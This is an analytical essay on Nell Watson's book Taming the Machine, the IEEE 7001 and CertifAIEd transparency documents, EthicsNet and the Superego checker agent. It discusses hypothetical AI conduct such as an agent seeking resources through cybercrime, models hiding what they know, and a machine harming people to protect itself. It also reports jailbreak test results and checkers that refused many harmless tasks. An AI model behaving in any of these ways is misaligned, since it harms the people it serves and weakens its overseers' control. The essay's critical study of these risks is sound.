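# Nell Watson's Taming the Machine and standards work on AI ethics

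## Nell Watson and the argument of Taming the Machine

Nell Watson, who also publishes as Eleanor Watson, is an engineer and AI ethicist in Belfast. Watson helps write technical standards and certification criteria for artificial intelligence, mostly in committees of the IEEE (the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, an international professional body). In May 2024, the London publisher Kogan Page released Watson's *Taming the Machine*, a general introduction to AI and its risks.

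Watson came to ethics from machine vision, which teaches computers to interpret images. On the Barefoot Innovation Podcast in early 2024, Watson recalled working around 2011 and 2012 at Watson's own start-up, which was trying to measure a person's body from two photographs. The hard part was separating the figure from the background. Hand-coded rules would capture the head but fail at the crotch, or find one arm but miss the other. The team then cut out several hundred figures manually and trained a neural network on them for an hour or two, which solved the problem. Watson became an evangelist for the technology, then grew uneasy about its misuse. By 2024 Watson had spent almost ten years working on standards and professional credentials, partly because Watson felt responsible for having patented some of the techniques.

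In November 2023, Jon Krohn introduced Watson on the Super Data Science Podcast as an AI ethics certification "maestro" at IEEE, a consultant to Apple on philosophical questions about machine intelligence, and president of the European Responsible AI Office (*A.I. Agents Will Develop Their Own Distinct Culture, with Nell Watson*, 2023). Watson was then finishing a doctorate in engineering at the University of Gloucestershire. In mid-2024, the hosts of London Futurists' *Taming the Machine, with Nell Watson* named two more roles: chair of IEEE's Transparency Experts Focus Group and leader of EthicsNet, an organisation that aims to teach machines prosocial behaviour. The publisher's current biography, Kogan Page's *Nell Watson*, lists Watson as chair of IEEE's expert group on agentic AI and describes earlier committee work on the transparency standard IEEE 7001 and on the transparency criteria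 of the certification programme now named CertifAIEd.

### Alignment, agents, standards and certificates

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend and value. Watson's stock example, in Kogan Page's *How to Prevent Powerful AI from Exceeding Our Grasp*, is an AI concierge asked to organise a picnic for a mosque. It might order ham sandwiches, which Watson calls value misalignment because the system has ignored what its clients hold dear. Or it could give every guest a biscuit and a shot glass of water, which is goal misalignment because the system has technically provided refreshments but not a picnic. A closely related failure in machine learning is reward hacking, in which a system finds a shortcut that scores well on its designers' chosen measure but defeats the purpose of that measure.

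Agentic AI pursues a goal through many steps that it chooses itself, with little supervision. In 2024, developers were building agents mainly by "scaffolding", which meant wrapping small programs around a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so that it could plan, check its own work and use tools. Watson also lists long- and short-term memory, internet access and the ability to spawn sub-agents for specialised tasks among an agent's features, in the passage of the book that Jo Ann Barefoot read out in the introduction to Barefoot Innovation Podcast's *Taming the Machine* (2024).

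A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance after a formal process. Certification is an assessor's finding that a product, service or organisation meets a set of criteria. A firm can follow a standard without seeking certification. IEEE also issues recommended practices, which are looser than its standards, and a committee may tighten them as a technology matures.

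Anyone may propose an IEEE standard. Watson described the process on the Super Data Science Podcast. The proposer submits a project authorisation request of four or five pages, and if it passes review, volunteers form a working group, with rules that stop any one party from dominating it. Their draft goes to a ballot, which Watson likened to peer review, and the group answers the comments before IEEE publishes the standard. Watson argued that standards can come sooner than regulation, because governments can seldom regulate a capability that is less than two years old, whereas practitioners can start at once. A government can later turn the standard into "soft law", Watson added, by requiring compliance in its tenders. Until then the plan depends heavily on voluntary uptake, which Watson conceded in the same interview was the weak point, since firms either had not heard of the standards or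 were too busy racing each other.

### What the book covers

Kogan Page published Watson's *Taming the Machine: Ethically Harness the Power of AI* on 3 May 2024. The book has 336 pages, and its stated readership is students, professionals and scholars. The opening chapters cover the history of AI, its promise and peril, robots, coordination and science. Chapters 6 to 12 cover governance, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy, fairness and security. The next chapters discuss AI in people's lives, with topics including education, synthetic media, brain-computer interfaces and "sirens and muses", meaning AI companions that seduce people or build them up. Chapter 19, "Humanity's Problem Child", is about safety, and chapter 20 is about value alignment. The remaining chapters cover regulation, "corporate egregores" (an egregore, in occult writing, is a group mind), the moral standing of machines,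 and artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking.

Watson wants readers to avoid both "complacent optimism" and "defeatist pessimism", according to the book's introduction, as quoted by London Futurists. Watson appeals to self-interest as much as to conscience, arguing that firms that rush into AI unprepared can expect scandals and may provoke harsh rules, while prepared firms get the benefits. Watson went further on the Super Data Science Podcast and predicted a moral panic, after which regulators would wipe out many business models overnight but spare firms that had already put standards in place.

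### Ethics and safety as one subject

The book's central claim is that AI ethics and AI safety, which Watson calls "separate yet interlinked", need each other. Ethics here means using AI responsibly, and safety means that the AI itself behaves well. Different people work on each, and Watson described the tension between them to Krohn. She said ethicists tell safety researchers to stop worrying about the future while algorithms are hurting real people, and safety researchers answer that they are trying to save the world.

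Watson argues that AI ethics and alignment support each other, like two columns that must rise together to form an arch. Ethical practice requires transparency about what a system does and for whose benefit, which also helps people notice when the system's goals have diverged from its makers'. Progress on alignment, in turn, produces machines that misread people less often. A filter that flags a chess player's talk of black versus white as racism is unfair because it misinterprets the text, as is one that rejects a CV from Scunthorpe because the town's name contains an obscenity.

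The argument holds in a weaker form than the arch suggests. Better alignment corrects unfairness that comes from misunderstanding, but not unfairness that the operator wants or tolerates. If an agency is content to treat foreign nationality as grounds for suspicion, a system that follows the agency's wishes more faithfully will do more harm. Watson's example of the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which a fraud-detection system disproportionately affected people whose first nationality was not Dutch, looks closer to that than to Scunthorpe. The other leading example, the Horizon system at the British Post Office, also fits awkwardly. Watson told Barefoot that it was designed to detect fraud, but it was accounting software with faults that produced false shortfalls, and people went to prison because the Post Office believed its computer over its staff. This is strong support for accountability,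 another of Watson's themes, but alignment research would have done little to help the sub-postmasters.

The two fields also have different transparency needs. Information that a customer or regulator needs, such as why a bank refused a loan, may be of little help to an engineer trying to find out whether a capable model is concealing something. So they share some tools and have good reason to read each other's work. That is a useful point for a manager in 2024, but it is a weaker claim than the one Podbean's *AI Moonshot* attributes to Watson, that the two sets of concerns are continuous.

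### Agents and the loss of control

Watson argues that people may lose control of AI agents just as the agents become more capable. An agent receives a broad mission and has to generate its own sub-goals. Money, computing power and influence help with almost any ambitious mission, so an agent may seek them without being asked. Safety researchers call such aims instrumental goals. Watson gives the example of an AI that sets out to cure a disease, reasons that it needs resources, and turns to cybercrime. Developers cannot easily predict which sub-goals will appear, and Watson adds that some systems are becoming able to hide what they know from their users.

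Watson's argument that resources are useful to an agent is hard to fault, but it does not follow that an agent will steal just because theft would help it, any more than a medical charity would. Whether the agent steals depends on what training has taught it to refuse. Watson's argument shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how likely it is. The article for Kogan Page acknowledges that many of these problems had so far appeared only in laboratories and thought experiments.

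An agent can also fail in a milder way, without any grand plan. Suppose a firm sets an agent to attack a simulated company network as a security exercise, but mistakenly leaves the simulation connected to the internet. The agent might break into a real company's systems while following its instructions. This differs from the disease-curing AI, which turns to crime as a means to a benign end, because here hacking is the assignment. The example doesn't show how often such failures happen, but it illustrates how an agent pursuing an assigned goal could cross a boundary its makers took for granted, as the concierge does with the ham sandwiches. On deception, Watson's article claims only that a system can hide what it knows, which doesn't mean that it is inclined to.

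The same worry led Watson to sign the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Watson told Krohn that each large jump in scale brings abilities nobody can foresee, and that one of those jumps might yield a dangerously independent model. The big companies, Watson said, had with one or two exceptions dismissed their ethics teams and shown that they would not regulate themselves. Watson signed despite two objections. Developers who ignored a pause would gain from it, and sounding the alarm too early might be crying wolf and make it impossible to stop three or five years later, when stopping would matter more. The second objection is serious, and Watson never quite answers it. Whether an early warning uses up credibility or builds it depends a good deal on what happens afterwards, which no signatory could know.

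In an interview early in 2024, Watson called agents the imminent next wave and expected them to help people with shopping and personal finance within "five to 10 years possibly earlier". They would also look for suitable investments and help negotiate contracts between people. Watson expected access to become cheap quickly, because prices were falling and open-source models sometimes caught up with the best proprietary ones in less than a year. Five years from the interview is 2029, so in December 2026 it is too early to call any part of the forecast wrong. A shopping agent would fulfil only the easier part of it, since filling a basket is simpler than weighing a saver's risk against the likely return.

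Watson also made a bolder prediction about whole companies of agents, with departments for design, testing and marketing under an artificial boss. Watson pointed to early experiments with such companies in 2023 and still presented "agentic corporations" as a coming disruption two years later, in the talk *Copilots, Meatpuppets, Cyborgs, and Centaurs* (Watson, 2025). In the same talk, Watson described the nearer forecast as already coming true, with AI systems increasingly able to form sophisticated plans and to assist human workers as co-pilots. A team of agents that solved a hard research problem under a human lead would not fulfil the corporate prediction, because a company also has to choose its projects and find customers. The experiments Watson cited had agents dividing up a task, which is weak evidence that a firm made of them could outpace ordinary companies.

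### Companions, and machines that might suffer

Watson worries about society as well as about rogue agents. In the interview with Krohn, Watson cites the motivational speaker Jim Rohn's saying that people become the average of the five people closest to them. Watson argues that if one or two of those five are machines, a person's values will drift towards the machines', and whoever sets the machines' values will gain great influence over the world. Watson adds that an AI companion can be a supernormal stimulus, something more enticing than anything in nature, like the brown beer bottles that Australian jewel beetles tried to mate with instead of each other. The conclusion about influence does not really need Rohn's saying, which is folk wisdom and too weak to support it. A company that tunes a system millions of people talk to every day has some influence over them, though it would take experiments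 to find out how much.

The most contestable argument in the book concerns the interests of machines. In *It would be within its natural right to harm us*, an extract printed by Live Science, Watson argues that some current AI systems are plausible candidates for a degree of sentience, because nobody understands consciousness well enough to say which systems have it, and basic feelings such as pleasure and pain may not require much intelligence. If these systems can suffer, Watson argues, people ought to take that suffering into account. Watson adds the prudential argument that a superintelligent AI might coexist more readily with people who respected its worth, whereas dismissing its "desires for self-protection" would invite conflict, in which the machine would have a natural right to do harm.

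The moral half of the argument succeeds as a plea for caution, since an open question about suffering on a possibly enormous scale deserves research and some modest precautions. But "we cannot rule it out" is a much weaker claim than "plausibly already", and Watson moves from one to the other within a few lines, just after granting that most experts think chatbots are not conscious. Watson's main example is Sydney, the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which expressed sadness at losing its memory of conversations and shame at the outbursts of its other instances. A model that has learned from human writing could produce such sentences whether or not it felt anything, so they cannot settle whether Sydney was conscious, and Watson's own phrase for them is "simulated emotions".

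The prudential half of the argument is weaker. Whether a machine retaliates depends on its goals and training, not on whether it has a right to self-defence. In ordinary ethics, such a right would cover only necessary and proportionate harm. The argument is also in tension with the chapters on safety. People must be able to stop or change an agent to keep control of it, but an agent whose wish to protect itself is respected might reasonably object. Watson does not explain in the extract how to meet both demands.

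### Reception

Choice, a review magazine for academic libraries, named Watson's *Taming the Machine* an Outstanding Academic Title for 2025, which is notable for an introductory book from a business publisher. Critical reviews are harder to find. The Book Publicist's *Nell Watson author of Taming the Machine in the media* counts 33 pieces of coverage, but the items it shows are mostly articles and expert comment on the news.

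In a friendly but disappointed review for Irish Tech News, *Taming the Machine*, Cocking (2024) found the book comprehensive on where AI might have an impact but thin on how anyone might harness it ethically. He came away with no strong message about ethics, though he allowed that he might have missed something. On the *Taming the Machine* page of NetGalley, a site that supplies advance copies to reviewers, early readers reported similar trouble with the book. One pointed out that ethics becomes the focus only at chapter 6. Another could not tell whether the book was meant for senior executives or data specialists, since the advice suited the former and the technical detail the latter.

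Some of this criticism is unfair to an introduction. Watson set out to give newcomers an accessible account of how AI works, what it might do and what can go wrong, and the NetGalley reader with the most complaints still recommended it to people new to AI. A survey of nearly thirty short chapters is not going to work out a theory of ethics. Yet readers will expect a method from the subtitle and the publisher's talk of practical insights. The "Leadership action points" that end each chapter ought to answer Cocking, but the same NetGalley reader judged them either too simple or too complex, with too few steps to follow. The action points in Watson's article for Kogan Page are questions: how much risk the organisation will tolerate, where AI is truly beneficial, and what opportunities an agent's independence might open up. A board could discuss them at length and still not know whether a particular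 system was transparent enough to deploy. For that, Watson refers readers to standards and certifications, which Watson called "a sort of an acid test" of a system or the organisation behind it on the Barefoot Innovation Podcast.

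## Two IEEE documents on transparency: the 7001 standard and the CertifAIEd criteria

Watson helped write two IEEE documents on transparency. IEEE 7001 is a formal standard that grades how well an autonomous system and its makers keep people informed. The CertifAIEd transparency criteria are a checklist for deciding whether an AI product should receive IEEE's ethics certificate. Both respond to the lack of agreement on what transparency means, despite wide support for it. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, cite a survey in which 73 of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines included transparency, and they complain that each set defines it vaguely and in its own way.

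IEEE approved 7001 in December 2021 and published it in March 2022. The 52-page *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems* (2022) lists 21 authors, with Watson second after the Bristol roboticist Alan Winfield. The 2021 paper, which Watson also co-wrote, explains the thinking behind the draft.

### How 7001 measures transparency

IEEE 7001 defines transparency as the transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest (neither false nor deceptive), relevant to the causes of some action or decision, and in a form the stakeholder can understand. Source code is therefore not transparent to a hospital patient. The standard applies to any system that can make its own decisions in response to input, so it covers chatbots and loan software as well as robots.

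The working group wrote separate requirements for five groups because each needs different information. End users need to be able to predict what the system will do. Bystanders and the wider public need to know that they are dealing with a machine and whether it is recording them. Safety certifiers need evidence of how the maker tested it. Accident investigators need a record of what happened, like the one in an aircraft's black box. Lawyers and expert witnesses draw on all of this, and also want to know how the company manages quality and ethical risk.

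Each group has its own scale from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Each level describes a feature, and the assessor checks only whether the system demonstrably has it. Level 1 is roughly what a well-designed system already offered in 2021. The working group deliberately set the higher levels beyond normal practice, and some depended on unfinished research. For robots, Winfield and colleagues summarise two of the five scales as follows.

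| Level | End users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot will behave in different circumstances | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's outputs |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
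| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | The reasons for those decisions as well |
| 5 | Not defined in the 2021 paper | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

Each level for investigators includes the ones below it, but a designer may offer users the interactive guide of level 2 without the plain manual of level 1. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (Winikoff, Thangarajah and Rodriguez, 2025) describes the missing top level for users as continuous explanation that adapts to the person's needs and situation. Level 3 for investigators posed a practical problem because no general standard for robot logs existed in 2021. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (2022) proposed a draft standard.

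### RoboTED, and what compliance means

Winfield and colleagues try the scales on RoboTED, a fictional teddy bear with Wi-Fi, a cloud-based chatbot, cameras for eyes and motorised limbs. An earlier risk assessment of the toy had found that a child might become addicted to it or believe that it cared for them, and that nobody could properly investigate an accident without a data log. For the 7001 assessment, Winfield and colleagues assume that the makers have since added a data recorder.

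RoboTED reaches levels 1 and 2 for users. Parents get a manual that explains the risks, including over-trust, and how to reduce them, and parents and children can use an interactive online guide. The toy reaches level 1 for the general public because it announces that it is a robot whenever it wakes up. It reaches level 2 for certifiers because it has passed a European safety standard for electric toys and its makers can supply descriptions of the system and of how they validated it. It also reaches level 2 for investigators, because of the new data log, and for lawyers, who can ask to see the ethical risk assessment.

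The public's score is the most telling of the five. Level 2 for bystanders covers information about the data a system collects, and RoboTED, which has cameras for eyes, scores only level 1. A visiting friend would learn that the bear is a robot but might not learn that it can record them. Anyone who reads the scores can spot this gap and ask the makers about it.

A buyer who is told only that RoboTED "complies with IEEE 7001" learns little about how transparent it is. A system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group, so a robot with a decent manual would qualify even if it kept no records. The threshold is low because no single pass mark would suit every product. The five groups' needs are independent of one another, and a music recommender does not need the same scrutiny as a self-driving car. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading and want makers to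 publish the whole profile. However, the bare claim is true under the standard's own rule, and it fits more easily on packaging than the profile does.

7001 leaves the question of how high a product should score to an ethical risk assessment, for which the paper recommends the British standard BS 8611. The paper's other example is an imaginary robot vacuum cleaner for hospitals, whose makers use the scales in advance as a specification. They choose level 3 for investigators and record why they go no higher: the machine has few behaviours and does not learn, so a log of its reasons would add little. This may be the best use of the standard, because it requires a firm to justify what it leaves out while changing the design is still cheap, and it gives critics something definite to dispute.

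### The CertifAIEd criteria

Watson chaired the volunteer group behind the CertifAIEd transparency criteria, with Jonathan Barr as vice chair and Ali Hessami as technical editor. IEEE released the criteria in 2022 as the *Ontological Specification for Ethical Transparency*, with a notice that the document is "NOT AN IEEE STANDARD". It therefore lacks the formal consensus behind 7001, but it covers the organisation as well as the product and leads to a certificate.

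The group began by listing drivers, which promote transparency, and inhibitors, which work against it. There are six drivers:

- the organisation's governance, capability and maturity
- clear and consistent operation of the system
- users' awareness that they are dealing with an AI
- confidence in the system's behaviour
- accessible and fair control and feedback
- upkeep of transparency over the system's whole life

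The three inhibitors are behavioural obfuscation (hiding side effects or deceiving people), concern with liability, and the protection of trade secrets. Listing them was a good idea because a checklist of only good practices would not show that a firm can sincerely want to be open and still publish almost nothing, for fear of legal claims or competitors.

The public annex turns the nine factors into 28 requirements, 26 of them mandatory. The other two are recommendations that the firm simulate how the system will operate before designing it, and that it model the system's interactions. Before the assessment, a risk-profiling exercise places the product in one of three impact levels. A low-impact product has to meet the fewest requirements, a medium-impact product more, and a product that could injure people or harm their welfare all of them.

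All 28 requirements in the annex are marked low impact, so they apply to every product, and they are only the top tier of a three-tier hierarchy. Readers can learn from the annex what every system must do, but not what additional requirements a medical system must meet compared with a music recommender. This omission is awkward for a scheme about transparency, though the outline is free to read.

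One mandatory requirement on awareness is that users can challenge the system's decisions "effectively and efficiently". The annex lists a mechanism for making such a challenge as evidence. The assessor then reports any critical findings and scores the whole factor from 1 to 5, where 1 means the product does not meet requirements, 3 means it meets the baseline and 5 means it excels. A 3 is usually a pass, although riskier elements may need a higher score.

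Suppose a bank's loan system refuses an applicant, and the bank shows the assessor a web form for appeals. The form is a mechanism, but its effectiveness depends on whether anyone with the power to reverse a refusal reads the appeals, how long they take, and how often they change the outcome. A good assessor would ask for this information, but the annex does not require it, and "meets baseline requirements" could describe either a working appeals process or one in which appeals are neglected. Two assessors could give the same bank different scores in good faith. At the time of the pilots, Kainos' *The future of trust in artificial intelligence* reported that Watson's work aimed at "credit-score-like" mechanisms. A credit score is calculated from data by a fixed formula, but the score here rests largely on the assessor's judgement.

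The drafting also needs revision. One mandatory requirement under liability reads "Presence of transparency-related legal cases of product", but the evidence listed for meeting it is an absence of such cases. Every requirement also applies to all five kinds of duty holder (developers, integrators, operators, maintainers and regulators). Read literally, this requires a regulator to design a system that behaves predictably. The group presumably meant each party to do its own share, but the annex does not say which party does what, and the parties would argue about this after an accident.

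### Whether the explanations are true

Much of the evidence that a system meets either document is paperwork. According to IEEE's brochure, a CertifAIEd applicant collects organisation charts, manuals, policies and audit reports into a "Case for Ethics", which an authorised certifier reviews before granting the mark. The list includes some evidence closer to the system, such as logs, accuracy figures and interviews with staff, but nothing on it requires the assessor to run the product and watch what it does. Several levels of 7001 are better in this respect, since anyone can press a button on a robot and see whether it gives an explanation.

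But a robot's explanation of its actions may be false. In 2021, Winfield and colleagues described the "why" and "what if" answers required at levels 3 and 4 of the users' scale as beyond the state of the art in robotics. Chatbots now give such answers fluently about almost anything, which makes these levels the easiest on the scale to fake. A modern RoboTED with a chatbot could give a child a reason for its wave even if the chatbot had no access to the program that moved its arm.

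Winikoff and colleagues make this criticism of 7001 directly. In its example of a medical diagnosis system that must answer doctors' "why" and "what if" questions, they found no check that the answers match the system's real reasons. They also asked ChatGPT to recommend activities for a city visit and explain its choices. They expected it to do badly, but it explained itself well. But they had no information on what anyone had done to make the explanations reflect its actual reasons, so they judged that nobody could rely on them.

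The definition in 7001 does require honesty, so a made-up reason would breach it. But an assessor who checks only that the "why" function is present would pass a system that gives plausible but false reasons. Winikoff and colleagues suggest looking for two cases in which the system behaves differently although everything its explanation mentions is the same. If a loan program refuses one applicant "because of your income" and accepts another with an identical income, then income cannot be the whole reason. This takes more work than confirming that the function exists, but an assessor can do it without examining the program's internal workings.

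Logs help when a system's reasons exist in a readable form. One of the systems Winikoff and colleagues assessed is a service robot whose planning software records what it did and why. They rated its explanations as reliable because they come straight from the planner. A large neural network has no such record. Its developers could log the reasoning that a model writes out before answering, which would seem to satisfy level 4 for investigators. But a model can answer without writing out its reasoning, and what it does write may not reflect how it reached the answer, so an investigator would need some independent reason to believe the log.

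### Privacy, secrecy and misplaced trust

Transparency can also conflict with other values, such as privacy. One mandatory CertifAIEd requirement is to log the system's behaviour for every input and periodically send the logs to a central server for audit. For RoboTED, the inputs are a child's voice and camera images. Another mandatory requirement is to let users decide how the system uses their data, and the annex sets no order of priority between the two. The makers of the imaginary vacuum cleaner avoid the problem by keeping personal data out of the log, but almost everything a talking toy hears is personal data.

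Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is often a system's first defence against attackers. The five groups in 7001 help here, because a maker can show source code to a certifier without showing it to the public. The CertifAIEd criteria are stricter about commercial secrets, and forbid organisations to use them as grounds for avoiding transparency. The evidence for this is a document that explains the firm's "choices and compromises", so in practice firms have some room to bargain. A firm's lawyers must also commit in advance to putting transparency first. I doubt many firms would agree to that for a voluntary certificate, and those that did would probably have the least to hide.

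Explanations can also make people over-confident in a model, according to research that Winfield and colleagues cite. A parent who hears RoboTED give a sensible reason for everything it does may leave a child alone with it for longer than is wise. The fourth CertifAIEd driver sets the wrong goal, "complete confidence in total system behavior". No learning system deserves that, and users are better off knowing when to doubt it. The detailed requirements are more sensible, as they include logging deviations and telling users what to do about them.

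### Uptake and the EU AI Act

The first CertifAIEd certificate is the best documented. In an account that IEEE published in 2021, Dietmar Schabus, a data scientist at the city-owned utility group Wiener Stadtwerke, described how the group's email classifier earned the mark for the City of Vienna. The program sorts more than 1,000 customer emails a day into about 15 categories, and a person then reads each one. Five experts assessed the program's risk to 26 ethical values and judged the risk low. The company then submitted a 150-page case with evidence on 43 criteria and received comments on each criterion. Schabus called the framework excellent, though he was writing for a company that had just passed.

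The pilot shows that an organisation can complete the process and learn from it. It did not test the transparency criteria, because the experts chose the accountability suite instead, and the stakes were low, since a failure meant a misfiled email. Five years later, Vienna is still the example on IEEE's European page. *Ethical Assurance of Technology through Standardisation & Certification* (Hessami, 2024) mentions pilots in community and financial services without naming the clients. The number of assessors has grown faster than the number of well-known certificates. Business Wire published a count of 167 credentialed people in 28 countries in November 2024, and IEEE's current list has about 300, including Watson.

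IEEE 7001 is available free through an IEEE programme, but its clearest applications are the fictional ones in the 2021 paper, and real products with a published five-group profile are hard to find. Researchers have used it more visibly. Winikoff and colleagues, for example, modelled their own scoresheet on it. IEEE volunteers are drafting another standard, 7999, under which an organisation could certify its practice against several ethics standards at once, including 7001. In April 2025 IEEE described that work as at an early stage.

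The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on AI, might have given firms a stronger reason to adopt either document. In *AI Watch*, written for the European Commission's research centre, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) compared a late draft of 7001 with the bill. They scored how broadly and deeply the draft covered each of the bill's relevant requirements, with 1 as full coverage. It got 0.75 for record keeping, 0.38 for human oversight and 0.22 for transparency. The bill's article on transparency was largely about what instructions for use must contain, whereas 7001 is mostly about explaining behaviour, which would account for the low score. They also found terms such as "appropriate" and "accessible" too loose for uniform assessment, but recommended that European standards bodies borrow from the draft's material on logging.

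IEEE 7001 can become part of a harmonised standard under the EU AI Act only if a European standards organisation borrows from it, because those organisations write the harmonised standards and IEEE is not one of them. A maker who follows a harmonised standard gets a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal, as the Joint Research Centre explains. The CertifAIEd criteria are further from that status because they are not a standard. IEEE advertises that its product certification "aligns with" the Act's requirements, which may well be true of much of the content but has no legal effect. A firm selling a high-risk system in Europe must still show that it meets the Act, whatever certification mark it holds, though it might be able to reuse the logs and manuals it prepared for the assessor.

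## Teaching machines values: EthicsNet and the Superego agent

A certificate can record that a firm took care over its AI system, but it doesn't give the system values. Watson has proposed two ways to do that. EthicsNet (2018) was to be a public collection of examples of considerate behaviour for machines to learn from. The Superego agent (2025) is a second AI that checks an agent's plans against written rules, some of which the user picks.

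### EthicsNet and its contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. Researchers used it to train computer vision models, and an annual contest to sort pictures into 1,000 categories gave them a shared measure of progress. In *How would you teach AI to be kind?*, Watson argued that machine ethics needed an equivalent, and that without a dataset all discussion of the subject "remains purely academic". The aim was only for machines to behave about as well as "a well-raised young human child or friendly dog". Most of the examples in the dataset would show prosocial behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps or considers other people, and some would show antisocial behaviour for contrast.

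The analogy works better for the contest than for the labels. Nearly everyone would label a photograph of a cat as a cat, but a photograph of one man hitting another could show assault, self-defence or play. Watson described part of this difficulty in an August 2018 interview, Irish Tech News' *Nell Watson on Artificial and Ethical Intelligence*, saying that most people can recognise prosocial behaviour from time to time but find it hard to put into words.

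Before building anything, EthicsNet asked the public for designs through HeroX, a website for prize contests. Up to five winners would share $10,000 in this "Guardians' Challenge". Judges marked entries out of 100. Viability, which included whether a small non-profit could afford the design, counted for 30 points. Cultural inclusiveness counted for only 10, though the contest was about whose manners machines should learn. On 2 September 2018 Watson announced the winners, with Gordon Worley in first place and Lim Swee Kiat as "honorable contender".

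Lim first considered training a program on Reddit posts, with uplifting news labelled as ethical and tips for cheating people labelled as unethical, but rejected the idea because the program might learn only which words go with which label, as a spam filter does. Such a program would do just as well if someone replaced "help" with "giraffe" throughout. Lim's entry, EmpathyNet, was instead a dataset of emotional cues. Software would scan films for shots in which a face fills more than a fifth of the screen and cut out each shot with its sound and subtitles. It would then blur the sound to remove the words but keep the pitch and speed.

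A typical test question would show a face and ask which of four sound clips belongs to it. The wrong clips would have to come from speakers of similar age and sex, so that a system couldn't just match a child's face to a child's voice. They would also have to express a different emotion from the correct clip, or the question would have more than one right answer.

EmpathyNet avoids much of the labelling problem because people agree more readily on whether a man is angry than on whether he ought to be. But it deals with emotions rather than right and wrong, and reading emotions well doesn't make someone ethical, since swindlers can do it too. A robot guided by people's reactions may also learn to please those present at the expense of everyone else. Lim presented EmpathyNet as only a small step towards EthicsNet's goal.

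### Worley's objection

Worley's winning entry argued against using a fixed dataset. Worley thought ethics was harder to put into a dataset than pictures, because people and animals learn how to behave by acting and seeing how others respond, and saw no reason to expect AI to be different. Drawing on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg, Worley added that moral learning goes through stages, and that a lesson suited to one stage is too crude for the next. For example, parents tell a small child always to hold hands when crossing the road and never to hit anyone, and they leave the exceptions for later.

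Worley therefore wanted EthicsNet to build a feedback channel into products that people already used, such as voice assistants. People would correct the assistant during ordinary tasks, and the assistant would signal how mature its understanding was so that they could adjust their corrections to match. Worley accepted that this would require partnerships with large AI companies and that people from different cultures would give conflicting corrections.

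The premise that AI must learn as animals do is weak. Language models have since learned a great deal about manners from text, without a body or a childhood. In 2020, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere released ETHICS, a dataset of written scenarios about justice, well-being, duties, virtues and common-sense morality. They found that language models could predict many widely shared moral judgements, though far from all. So it is feasible to build a dataset of labelled ethical examples, at least for cases on which most people agree.

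Worley was closer to the truth about training. Developers made chatbots polite largely by having people rate their answers, which is more like correction on the job than studying a collection of kind acts. A system can also predict that people will call an act cruel and still do it. The objection seriously weakens the case for using EthicsNet to teach good behaviour, though it could still serve as a benchmark.

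EthicsNet does not appear to have released either kind of dataset. In June 2020, Future Grind's *AI Ethics and Social Reform with Nell Watson* still described EthicsNet as crowdsourcing the datasets.

### How the Superego agent works

EthicsNet looked for behaviour that almost everyone would welcome, while Watson's later research deals with values on which people differ. In March 2025, *Choice Vectors* (Watson, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposed aligning an AI with one person through either-or choices. Three months later, *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (Watson, Amer and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Superego agent, named after Freud's term for the conscience. It leaves the working agent (the "inner agent") unchanged and checks that agent's plans before they take effect.

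The user chooses one or more "Creed Constitutions", which are written sets of rules for, say, a vegan, an observant Jew or a school. The user also sets how strictly each one applies, from 1 (a gentle suggestion) to 5 (an absolute mandate). A "universal ethical floor", which no user can switch off, forbids overtly harmful, unethical or illegal actions. It draws on the guidelines for AI agents that Watson helped to write.

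The journal version of *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego* (2025) gives the order of the checks. Suppose a user has set the vegan constitution to 5, with an exception for second-hand leather, and asks a shopping agent for walking boots. The agent finds a new leather pair and prepares to pay.

1. The checker intercepts the purchase and fetches the floor, the user's constitutions and their settings.
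2. It compares the purchase with the floor. Buying boots breaks none of those rules. If it did, the checker would block the purchase whatever the user's settings.
3. It compares the purchase with the vegan constitution and records a violation at level 5.
4. It blocks the purchase, because level 5 is absolute. At level 3 it would propose a change, such as synthetic boots, or ask the user if the listing did not make clear whether the leather was second-hand.

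A language model makes the difficult judgements in this procedure, such as whether an action violates a rule, so the procedure is less predictable than it looks. The dial is also imprecise, because Watson and colleagues describe levels 1 and 2 together as preferences and levels 3 and 4 together as strong recommendations. A user therefore has little way of knowing what moving from 3 to 4 will do.

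A prototype website, Creed.Space, lets people choose constitutions and compare an AI's answers with and without them. It can also pass the constitutions to other systems, including Anthropic's Claude, through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools and data. Watson and colleagues plan a marketplace where communities could publish constitutions and adapt one another's.

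### What the tests measured

Watson and colleagues used two existing benchmarks, HarmBench and AgentHarm. They took the "human jailbreaks" from HarmBench, which are prompts people wrote to trick models into giving harmful answers. AgentHarm contains harmful tasks for agents to carry out, along with harmless ones to test whether a checker refuses too much.

| Measure | Model | Without Superego | With Superego |
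|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | GPT-3.5 Turbo | about 12% | about 2% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 2.1% |
| Jailbreaks that succeeded | GPT-4o | 0.7% | 0.025% |
| Harmful tasks refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.6% | 99.4% |
| Harmful tasks refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.0% | 100%, then 96.6% after tuning |
| Harmless tasks refused | Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 5% | about 75%, then about 50% after tuning |
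| Harmless tasks refused | Claude Sonnet 4 | about 2.3% | about 52%, then 2.27% after tuning |

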